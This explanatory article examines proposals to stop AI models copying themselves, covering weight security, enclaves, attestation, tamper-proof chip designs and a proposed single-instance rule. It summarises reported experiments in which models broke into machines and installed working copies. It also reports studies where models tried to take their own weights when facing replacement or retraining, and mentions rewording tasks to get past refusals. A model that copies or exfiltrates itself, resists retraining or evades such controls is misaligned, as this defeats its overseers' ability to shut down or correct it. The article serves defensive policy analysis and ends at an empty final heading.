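# Model weights that can be moved but not copied, as a control on AI self-replication

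## Why model weights are easy to copy and what a ban on copying would require

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires during training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of which calculations happen in which order, they determine what the model does. A computer stores the weights as a file, and anyone who can read a file can copy it. Researchers in computer security and AI safety have asked whether hardware or a protocol could let weights move from one machine to another without creating a second working copy at any point.

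The main concern is self-replication, in which a model sets up another working instance of itself on other hardware without human help. If a misaligned model (one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions) has copies elsewhere, switching off the original achieves little, and the copies can use more computing power and work together. Researchers have run experiments in which models copied themselves, and one published proposal would limit frontier models, the most capable ones, to a single instance.

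### Weights, inference and instances

Inference means running a trained model. A computer combines the user's input with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions to compute an output. A language model produces text this way, a fragment at a time. The weights normally don't change during inference.

Before a model can run, a server has to read the model's weights file from storage into the memory of the server's processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs). Each loaded, running copy of the model is called an instance. A large provider runs many instances, and each can serve many conversations at once, so the number of people using a model is a poor guide to the number of instances.

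Starting a model on a server copies its weights from storage into memory, so both hold the same numbers, and there may be backups too. A rule against every copy would forbid starting the model, so a workable ban has to specify which copies count.

The size of the file is only a modest obstacle to copying. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, can transmit that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, both the size and the time double.

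Defenders can make copying take much longer by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced preliminary limits of this kind when it tightened its security in May 2025. The limits take advantage of the file's size, because an unusually large outbound flow reveals the copying and a slow one takes a long time. A hypothetical cap of 10 megabits per second would stretch the 13 minutes to just over nine days. The file could still be copied, but defenders would have more time to notice.

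### Why digital data has no natural "move"

A computer can usually move a file within a single drive by changing the entry that records where the file belongs. Moving it to another drive means copying the file and then deleting the original, an extra step that moving a physical object doesn't require. Microsoft's *MoveFileExA function (winbase.h)*, the reference page for a Windows function that moves files, explains that Windows "simulates" a move between drives this way. If the copy succeeds but the deletion fails, the function still reports success and leaves the original where it was.

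That is a sensible choice for ordinary users, since two copies of a thesis are better than none, but it is the wrong default for a ban on copying. If the sending machine deletes its file only after the copy has arrived, two complete files exist for a while, and both remain if the deletion fails or is deliberately skipped. If it deletes the file first, a broken connection can destroy the only copy. The receiver cannot tell from the file whether the original was deleted, because the bits are the same either way, so somebody or something has to enforce the deletion on the sending machine.

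The entertainment industry spent years on a version of this problem, and security researchers were scathing about its chances. Schneier (2001), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*, called it a "natural law of the digital world" that anyone with a digital file can make as many copies as they like. He argued that encrypting a film or song doesn't prevent this, because the player must contain the decryption key to play it. He added that a safe that defeats 99.9% of burglars is a good safe, but one skilled person who breaks a copy-protection scheme can package the break as software and give it to everyone else. Wallach (2001), in *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed*, looked at schemes in which a file carries a marker limiting further copies. These work only while every device enforces the limit, so they fail once one manufacturer or hobbyist produces a device that doesn't.

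How much of this applies to model weights depends on who has them. A film studio has to give both the film and the player to millions of customers, some of them hostile. A developer that keeps its weights private can confine them to a few data centres and let customers send in questions over the internet, which makes the weights far easier to protect. The pessimists of 2001 are right about open-weight models, whose weights are, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts it, "freely available for download". A developer can stop offering such a model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. Any ban on copying can therefore apply only to weights that have never been released or leaked.

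### What a ban would have to control

A ban on copying would aim for what computer scientists call single-instance semantics. This guarantees that a model never has more than a fixed, authorised number of working instances, even when it changes machines. That number could be one, but a commercial service would almost certainly need more. The guarantee rules out unauthorised instances, but it does not limit how much a model does, since a single instance on ample hardware can do a great deal of work.

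There are three things a defender might control to get there: the file, the key that makes the file usable, and the running instance.

Controlling the file means keeping the weights in few places and monitoring every way they could leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. It favours this approach because monitoring what a model is doing requires monitoring every instance, which is hopeless if the weights could be anywhere. It recommends holding them at a small number of physical sites, under security that another party can verify. This defence fails if even one complete copy gets out, and the paper warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

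A defender can instead encrypt the file and control the key. Copies of the encrypted file are then harmless, and the data that must not be copied shrinks from a terabyte to a key that is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes. But a key that small could escape through any practical limit on outbound traffic without being slowed. Encryption therefore helps only if the key can be kept somewhere that uses it without revealing it. Schneier's objection also still applies, because ordinary inference needs the weights in decrypted form, so they must be readable somewhere.

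Even perfect control of the key does not limit how many instances run. Someone entitled to start the model once could start it on two machines without stealing anything or breaking any encryption. To control instances, a trusted party or device has to track where the model is running, refuse a second start, and make sure the old instance has stopped for good before a new one takes over. Of the three controls, this comes closest to allowing only one instance at a time. Software alone cannot provide it, because whoever controls the machine can copy the software and any counter it keeps. Nearly every serious proposal therefore relies on hardware.

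### Hardware that keeps a secret

A bank card is a familiar example of such a device. Its chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign data. According to EMVCo (2025), the body behind the specifications for chip cards, the card uses this key to authenticate itself and the transaction to the shop's terminal, without the two having to share a secret. Cryptomathic, a cryptography company, explains that cards of an older design presented the same signed data at every purchase, so a fraudster could record and replay it, while newer cards sign unpredictable data that differs with each transaction. A recording of one purchase therefore can't be reused for another, and the key needed to produce a new signature stays in the chip.

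Some processors offer a more general form of the same service. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how it works. The processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. The program works on the decrypted data inside the enclave, and the hardware encrypts the results when they leave the enclave for memory. The operating system schedules this activity, but both it and an administrator with full control of it should have access only to encrypted data.

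Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running on which genuine chip, gives a remote customer reason to believe that this is really happening. The processor produces a report containing a fingerprint of the program, the processor's model, the version of its built-in software and an identifier unique to the chip, and signs it with a key held in the hardware. The customer traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program they expected. ANSSI stresses that both checks are necessary, because a genuine chip may be running a corrupted program, and the right program may be running outside any enclave.

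The third tool is sealing, which means encrypting data so that only a given program on a given chip can decrypt it. Someone who copies sealed weights to another machine gets a terabyte of data they can't decrypt.

Sealing ties data to one chip and makes it useless on any other, so sealing alone does not work for a model that has to move. ANSSI describes an alternative in which a trusted third party holds the decryption key and releases it to a machine that has passed attestation. It expects this arrangement to be more common in cloud computing because it allows programs to change machines. But the third party could also release the key to a second machine while the first is still running. Attestation does not prevent this, because it can show that a genuine enclave is running the right program but not that no other enclave is doing the same. For a model that moves, single-instance semantics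 therefore depend on the key holder keeping track of where the model is running.

Comparing an enclave to a bank card makes the enclave look more secure than it is, for two reasons. First, the card guards a short number and occasionally computes a signature with it, whereas an enclave holding a large model has to decrypt and use an enormous secret at full speed for every piece of output. Second, ANSSI notes that enclave vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, so they do not promise protection from someone with physical access to the server. ANSSI adds that researchers have regularly circumvented enclave protections over the past ten years, and that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator mounting a targeted attack. ANSSI still recommends enclaves as one of several layers of defence.

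### A thief and a model that copies itself

A thief or the model itself could make unauthorised copies, and the two threats require overlapping but different defences. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's public commitments on dangerous capabilities, included containment measures meant to cover both. Its examples were a malicious actor stealing a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

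Most of the published work on weight security focuses on theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the best-known study, which the security company's chief executive wrote with colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defined five levels of security against them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights or closely tied to them, so someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and redistribute the model without them.

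A thief has to exfiltrate the weights, meaning remove them from the systems where their owner keeps them. A self-replicating model could instead start a second instance on spare servers in its developer's own data centre. Limits on outbound traffic would not prevent this, because the weights would never leave the data centre, but control over keys or instances might.

To copy its own weights, a language model would need to reach the file through the tools and permissions people have given it, because it cannot work out the weights by reasoning about them. But it already runs on its developer's machines, and developers increasingly let models write and execute code there. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider a misaligned system that writes attack code and runs it on its host "to exfiltrate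 itself and self-replicate". They propose treating the system like an employee who might be disloyal, with its own identity, the fewest permissions its task allows, and logs of what it does. They call their thinking here "particularly tentative".

Narrow permissions, tight interfaces around the weights, limits on outbound traffic and encryption during use all make copying harder, whether a person or the model itself attempts it. The model is easier to restrain in one respect. Shah and colleagues observe that a coding agent might manage with read-only internet access and a short list of sites it may write to, which would be unworkable for a human engineer. A model also can't physically open a server, although they raise the possibility that it could recruit a person to help.

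Enclaves need more care because they keep the rest of the machine from reading their contents but do not stop the program inside from sending its secrets out. ANSSI makes this point about any compromised program, but it matters especially here because the model runs inside the enclave along with its weights. The enclave provides most of the protection against a thief on the host machine, but protection against the model depends on whether the surrounding code inside the enclave gives it any way to reach the weights or the key.

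## Experiments in which models copied themselves

Most published experiments on self-replication give a model the tools it needs and tell it to copy itself. They measure capability, which is whether the model succeeds when it tries. Testing for propensity, which is whether the model would try unprompted, requires a different kind of experiment. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* and say that their experiment measures capability.

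### Early tests

In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose team later became the evaluation organisation METR, tested simple language-model agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with unfamiliar problems. They expected that once a system could do these things, it would be much harder to put bounds on what else it could do.

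In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could already replicate themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B set up a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90%. Critics thought the task was too easy. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the models copied their weights and supporting software and adapted to errors, but says this falls short of METR's threshold. The models already had access to the copy's destination, and ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. In later experiments, researchers made models break into the target machine first, then checked whether the copies could do the same.

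RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), scores the component skills of self-replication separately. AISI does not claim that a model with all of these skills could replicate from start to finish. The models it tested were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and to keep their access. Air and colleagues, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, say that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI adds that the improvement has appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

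### Palisade's break-in and copying tests

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested ten models in more than 1,000 runs. In the main experiment, an agent started on one isolated machine and had to take control of a second, which ran a web application with a security flaw. It then had to install a working AI model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

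The four open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. They also copied the software that runs inference and their harness, the program that lets a model issue commands and read the results. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights are on their developers' servers and the researchers reached them over the internet. They copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, about 119 gigabytes of data. (The number in a Qwen model's name gives its parameters in billions.)

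| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 | 100% | 16% |
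| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 94% | 33% |

The closed models almost always succeeded in breaking into the target. Claude Opus 4 took control of it in every run but produced a working copy in only 6% of them. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was no better at breaking in but produced a working copy in 81% of runs. Nearly all the improvement was therefore in moving a very large file and getting it to run on an unfamiliar machine. The open-weight models handed the copying to a second agent. When a run failed after that, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

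The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. With refusals counted, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 15% and Qwen3.5-122B in 7%. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%. Air and colleagues say this model "matches" GPT-5.4, but the two used different harnesses, and the Qwen model had a much smaller set of weights to move.

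The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies, since a copy that can't is a limited threat. They gave a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B a new target with a different flaw, and it produced another working copy in 9% of runs. At the third step the rate was 6%. If each copy had a single attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be roughly one in a thousand, though a real replicator could try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one prompt at the start and no human help afterwards. The last copy could still have continued when the researchers ended the experiment.

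The targets were all very weak. Each had a single, easy flaw and none of the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. The applications also stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them, the prompt named the target, and the harness approved every command automatically. Every target also had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough GPU memory is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

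Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company needs 10 days to detect an intrusion. Both points seem right, and they apply to different networks. An outbound limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch a 119-gigabyte transfer to about 26 hours, but only an organisation that expects the problem will have set such a limit.

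### Spreading the agent without the weights

A replicator can spread without bringing its weights to every machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, around an open-weight model small enough to fit on one GPU. They released it in 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security flaws. After seven days, it had spread to an average of 61.8% of the network, in as many as seven generations. They left out features that would have helped it hide and have withheld its code.

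The 61.8% figure is for copies of the worm, many of which had no model of their own. The worm installed the weights on machines with a GPU. On smaller devices it installed only the agent software, which sent its queries to one of the GPU machines. A limit on model instances would therefore not limit the number of agents, because one instance can serve many of them. It would still give defenders a useful target, because shutting down a GPU machine cuts off the model for every agent that depends on it.

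*Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how AI agents could spread without copying model weights. In frameworks such as OpenClaw, agents differ from one another in a set of text files totalling around 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the data in the Palisade transfers. Such an agent could copy those files and use whatever model it can reach. Controls on weights would not detect this. The company providing the model could cut the agent off, but only after identifying it among its ordinary customers.

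### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

All the replicators above needed a GPU somewhere. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a model could replicate without one. Their post for Anthropic reports several experiments that are easy to confuse with one another.

One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, among them. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 100-word answer would take nearly six minutes. The researchers installed the model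 themselves, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), so no model copied anything.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to install and run a different small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Nolan reports that small models did better at this kind of task when earlier copies had left them notes, with success rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman point out that ordinary malware can't work out how to run on an unfamiliar device in this way.

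The test that drew most attention used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network isolated by a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to spread a working model to all of them. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, although Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can do so too. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the devices made the task easier by accepting connections without a login, which led Anthropic's researchers to call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

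In that test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on the emulated devices, rather than copying itself, because it was too large for them. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' software had launched the programs and that the instructions had told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, and it still failed to show what the headline claimed. He is right that a model directing copies from outside is not self-replication. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman conceding this point, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But Kurtzer's objection doesn't apply to the Palisade chain, in which each copy launched the next from its own machine.

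Zhou and Freeman forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on these tasks by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. Copies of such a model would take days to double in number, and there would be no central point at which to switch them off. They would also have little computing power for the number of machines they used. 量子位 repeats a calculation from the post about a real network of hijacked devices that reached two million machines at its peak. In groups of 15, those machines could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with a combined output equal to around 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU.

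### Whether models try to copy themselves

There is less evidence on how readily models try to copy themselves, and the results depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and others, who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. They also cite Meinke and others, who found that frontier models sometimes try to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them. Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the version of the test, and in 0.5% of trials in the comparison condition.

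Researchers had designed all of these situations to elicit self-replication. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as scores for the ability to self-replicate rose. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate, but they expect training on long tasks to encourage one, since an agent that survives longer gets more done. Their experiment doesn't test this prediction.

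Refusals offer some protection but are unreliable. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first step, none at the second and 78% at the third. The researchers suspect that a target's name in the prompt caused some of the difference. Rewording the task as a competition or a safety test could get around a refusal, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

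Developers' rules have meanwhile moved away from using replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once required such safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced this ability to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now treats it as a research topic that no longer delays a release. Models' measured ability to replicate rose sharply over the same period, which makes the timing awkward, although a company could reasonably answer that its models have shown little inclination to do so.

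### Weights that are already public

Every model that copied itself in these experiments had public weights. The weights of GLM-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B are also public, so GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B could have downloaded Llama 3.1 8B. No copying control can recall any of these models. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent worked out that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often.

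A control could still cover the Claude and GPT models, any other model whose developer has kept the weights private, and future open-weight models until their release. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists one closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, among those in Anthropic's tests. But none of the experiments had a closed model try to take its real weights from its developer's servers. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install a model once it has the file, and doesn't measure how well Anthropic protects the file.

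For now, the size of these models makes them harder to copy. Nolan reports estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some frontier models. At 8 bits each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes, about 42 times as much data as the Palisade agents moved, and few machines outside a data centre could run a model that large. A closed model could avoid copying its own weights by installing its harness and instructions on top of public weights, as Opus 4.6 in effect did, or by training a replacement through distillation. A copying control would not block the first route, which uses no secret weights, but the new agent would have only the public model's abilities.

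A closed model could start an unauthorised copy inside its developer's own data centre, where limits on outbound traffic don't apply. METR studied this with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, METR's May 2026 report concludes that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments, meaning instances that pursue goals their developer might oppose.

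## A proposed single-instance rule for frontier models

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a single-instance rule as part of a defence of open weights. Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models mostly hides the risk, because people who can't get a model openly turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools. He advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and is concerned with countries that can't train their own models. He cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of them offered GPUs. A country without that hardware can still download a model trained elsewhere and adapt it to local needs.

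He accepts that the same download lets a user remove the model's safeguards, and cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. But the experiment also worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune (train further), so he thinks keeping weights private leaves much of the problem unsolved. He proposes letting weights circulate and instead governing the chips that run them, since chips, unlike files, are physical objects.

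### The three rules

Gomes proposes three minimal rules for chips capable of attestation. One is a logging rule for training runs above a compute threshold set well below the frontier. The hardware would produce a signed record of how much computation and which chips each run used.

The single-instance rule applies above a higher threshold, "corresponding roughly to current frontier models". These models "must be bound to attested deployment instances, preventing unauthorized replication". A frontier model would run only on hardware that could prove what it was running, and unauthorised instances would not work.

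Under the check-in rule, the hardware must regularly prove to a licensing or oversight authority that it still complies. A missed check-in reduces what the hardware can do but doesn't shut it down immediately. The rules depend on one another, because without the training records nobody could be sure which models the single-instance rule covered.

The single-instance rule would keep frontier models off any hardware that can't attest. This seems to contradict Gomes's claim that the three rules do not restrict how anyone deploys a model.

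Gomes also sets out a table of five threats, with hardware, software, institutional and legal responses to each. Single-instance enforcement appears once, as a hardware response to "covert large-scale deployment". The same row lists metering and monitoring of use, audits, and liability for platforms that host unattested deployments. The other four threats are the removal of safeguards, the extraction or distillation of models, sanctions evasion and large-scale misuse. None of the five is a model copying itself. The rule could still apply to self-replication, since it covers unauthorised instances regardless of who starts them, but Gomes doesn't argue for it on those grounds.

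### The chip that would enforce them

As early as 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested that secure AI hardware might one day guarantee that "a model will never leave a particular chip". Gomes relies mainly on a more elaborate design called FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

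A FlexHEG device puts an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof physical case together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect, encrypt, sign or block whatever goes in or out. If sensors detect an attempt to open the case, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

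*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the design, proposes the feature that matters most for copying. Once a model's training passes a compute threshold, the guarantee processor could block the weights from leaving the chip unless it has encrypted them for other FlexHEG chips. The developer could limit decryption to particular chips, such as those of its customers, or allow every FlexHEG chip to decrypt the weights.

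Allowing every FlexHEG chip would come close to what Gomes wants. Anyone with the right hardware could download the model and run it privately with its safeguards in place, while a copy on any other hardware would be unreadable. But this is less open than what he defends, because he defines open weights as available for "download, execution, and adaptation", and the encryption is partly meant to stop people modifying the weights without approval. A ministry that wanted to retrain the model on its own language might have to ask permission, and Gomes doesn't explain how he would reconcile that restriction with his definition.

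FlexHEG is also far from being a product. Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but a GPU gives off far more heat and needs much faster connections. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all the traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. They consider it unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. They were building a proof of concept for under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

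*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, reports about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nevertheless gives hardware-enabled monitoring its lowest grade for readiness, defined as lacking even functional prototypes. That grade may be too harsh given the demonstration, but it seems fair for a device meant to withstand attack by a government.

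Gomes would also accept hardware with ordinary enclaves, but he says these are currently practical for smaller models, and the single-instance rule covers only the largest.

### How many is "single"?

Gomes probably doesn't mean a literal limit of one instance, which would end most commercial services. He writes "instances" in the plural and forbids only unauthorised replication. He cites two research prototypes, TALOS and Keyfort, as partial foundations, and the property he quotes from TALOS is a one-to-one match between running programs and their identifiers. On this reading, a provider could hold 10,000 licences for a model, but the hardware would stop it from running two instances on one licence.

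That rule would be workable, but it leaves the total number of instances to whoever issues the licences, and Gomes doesn't say who that is or how they should choose the number. He suggests regional attestation authorities under organisations such as the African Union, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His list of what the international body would verify includes training compute, the type and size of the model, completed safety evaluations, and declared limits on where and how people may use it, but not the number of running instances.

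He also doesn't define an instance. A frontier model runs on several chips at once, and providers start and stop replicas as demand changes or machines fail. A central register would have to approve every start, perhaps thousands a day. It could instead give each provider an allowance of instances, but that would require a trustworthy count at the provider's end.

FlexHEG doesn't solve this by itself. Petrie and colleagues say that devices could log where they send a model's weights, which would let a developer prove that the weights had only ever gone to a specific set of FlexHEG chips. This limits where the model can run, but only indirectly limits how many instances can run at once. If 800 chips can decrypt a model and each instance needs eight, at most 100 instances can run at once. If the developer had authorised 60, the chips could still run 40 more.

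That spare room matters for self-replication because the encryption would not stop a model from starting a rogue instance on its developer's own authorised chips. A trustworthy count of running instances might stop it. But counting across many machines is hard to reconcile with a design whose basic functions are supposed to work without "phoning home", because no chip can detect on its own what the others are running.

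Check-ins would help only if they were frequent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a device that might have to install an update every three months. At that interval, an authority might learn of an extra instance up to three months late. Even then, Gomes's penalty for a missed check-in is reduced capability, which would slow a rogue copy but not stop it.

The compute threshold has gaps too. Gomes gives no figure for it. He criticises the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because such thresholds give regulators little control over smaller models that people adapt and run on their own machines. His single-instance rule has the same weakness. The open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments would probably fall below a frontier threshold, so the rule would not cover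 them even if their weights were not already public. It is also unclear whether "current" frontier means the frontier of April 2026 or the frontier at any given time. If the threshold rises with the frontier, each generation of models would become exempt as newer ones overtook it, although the older models would be no less capable than before.

### What one instance can do

Even if somebody kept an accurate count, an operator with a handful of licensed instances could still do a great deal of harm without copying anything, because each instance can serve many users or, as in the worm experiment, many agents. The hardware would not necessarily detect the harm either. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security flaws, where the chip can't determine whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

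The rule is therefore a weak defense against the threat Gomes pairs it with, which is secret large-scale use of a model. The metering and monitoring in the same row of his table measure the scale of use directly.

A single-instance rule would be more useful against a model that copies itself, because it could make shutdown effective. If every instance needs a licence that expires, an authority can shut them all down by refusing to renew. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only reliable remote off switch, since the chip's owner can block a "stop" signal but can't forge a renewal.

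### Older chips and offline sites

Data centres will keep using chips without attestation for years. Gomes calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one", and compares it to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, which allowed several years for the change. He argues that the ungoverned share of computing power will shrink if every new AI chip has the controls.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work in earnest. If they had started when Gomes published his proposal, it would end between the beginning of 2030 and early 2034.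 Adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware, the built-in software that controls them, would be quicker but less secure.

The comparison with ozone is only partly convincing. Any reduction in emissions of an ozone-depleting chemical does some good, but a single cluster of old chips is enough to run an unauthorised copy of a model. Encrypted export reduces this problem considerably, because old chips could not decrypt weights exported from a FlexHEG device. It does not protect models trained on ordinary chips, and all current models are trained that way.

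Gomes's broader defence is that controls need only make evasion harder, just as door locks are worthwhile although they don't prevent every burglary. This is a good argument for governing chips, because an attacker has to defeat each device separately. It is weaker for weights because, as Schneier said of copy protection, one person who breaks it can supply everyone else. Petrie and colleagues recognise this difference, saying that making data expensive to extract from each device is enough against some threats, but that preventing even one leak would be better against others.

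Some military, industrial and government sites have no permanent network connection. Gomes proposes licences that the hardware can check locally and that operators renew when they have a connection or receive a delivery, with inspections where necessary. Petrie and colleagues add that a one-way link could bring licences in without letting data out. This should work for expiry dates, but less well for a count of running instances, which depends on what is running elsewhere. Gomes accepts some loss of real-time enforcement in order to respect national sovereignty.

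### Whether chipmakers would cooperate

Gomes thinks the main obstacle is adoption, not technical feasibility. Nvidia designs most of the relevant chips and TSMC makes them, so very few companies would have to agree. He expects them to prefer one international standard to many conflicting laws, and suggests governments could offer looser export controls in return for built-in safeguards.

Events in the United States partly support him, although the demands there are much more modest. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's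 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

Reuters reported that Foster also planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence. This is closer to what Gomes has in mind, but neither measure would count instances of a model. Nvidia has said there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, according to the Taipei Times (2025). FlexHEG's designers would reply that their mechanism is neither secret nor a backdoor, since anyone could audit it.

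Congress may act without waiting for the industry. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott has backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). These bills could produce some of the hardware Gomes's proposal needs, but they could also make his international agreement harder to reach. Beijing has already condemned the campaign for such measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

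### Civil liberties

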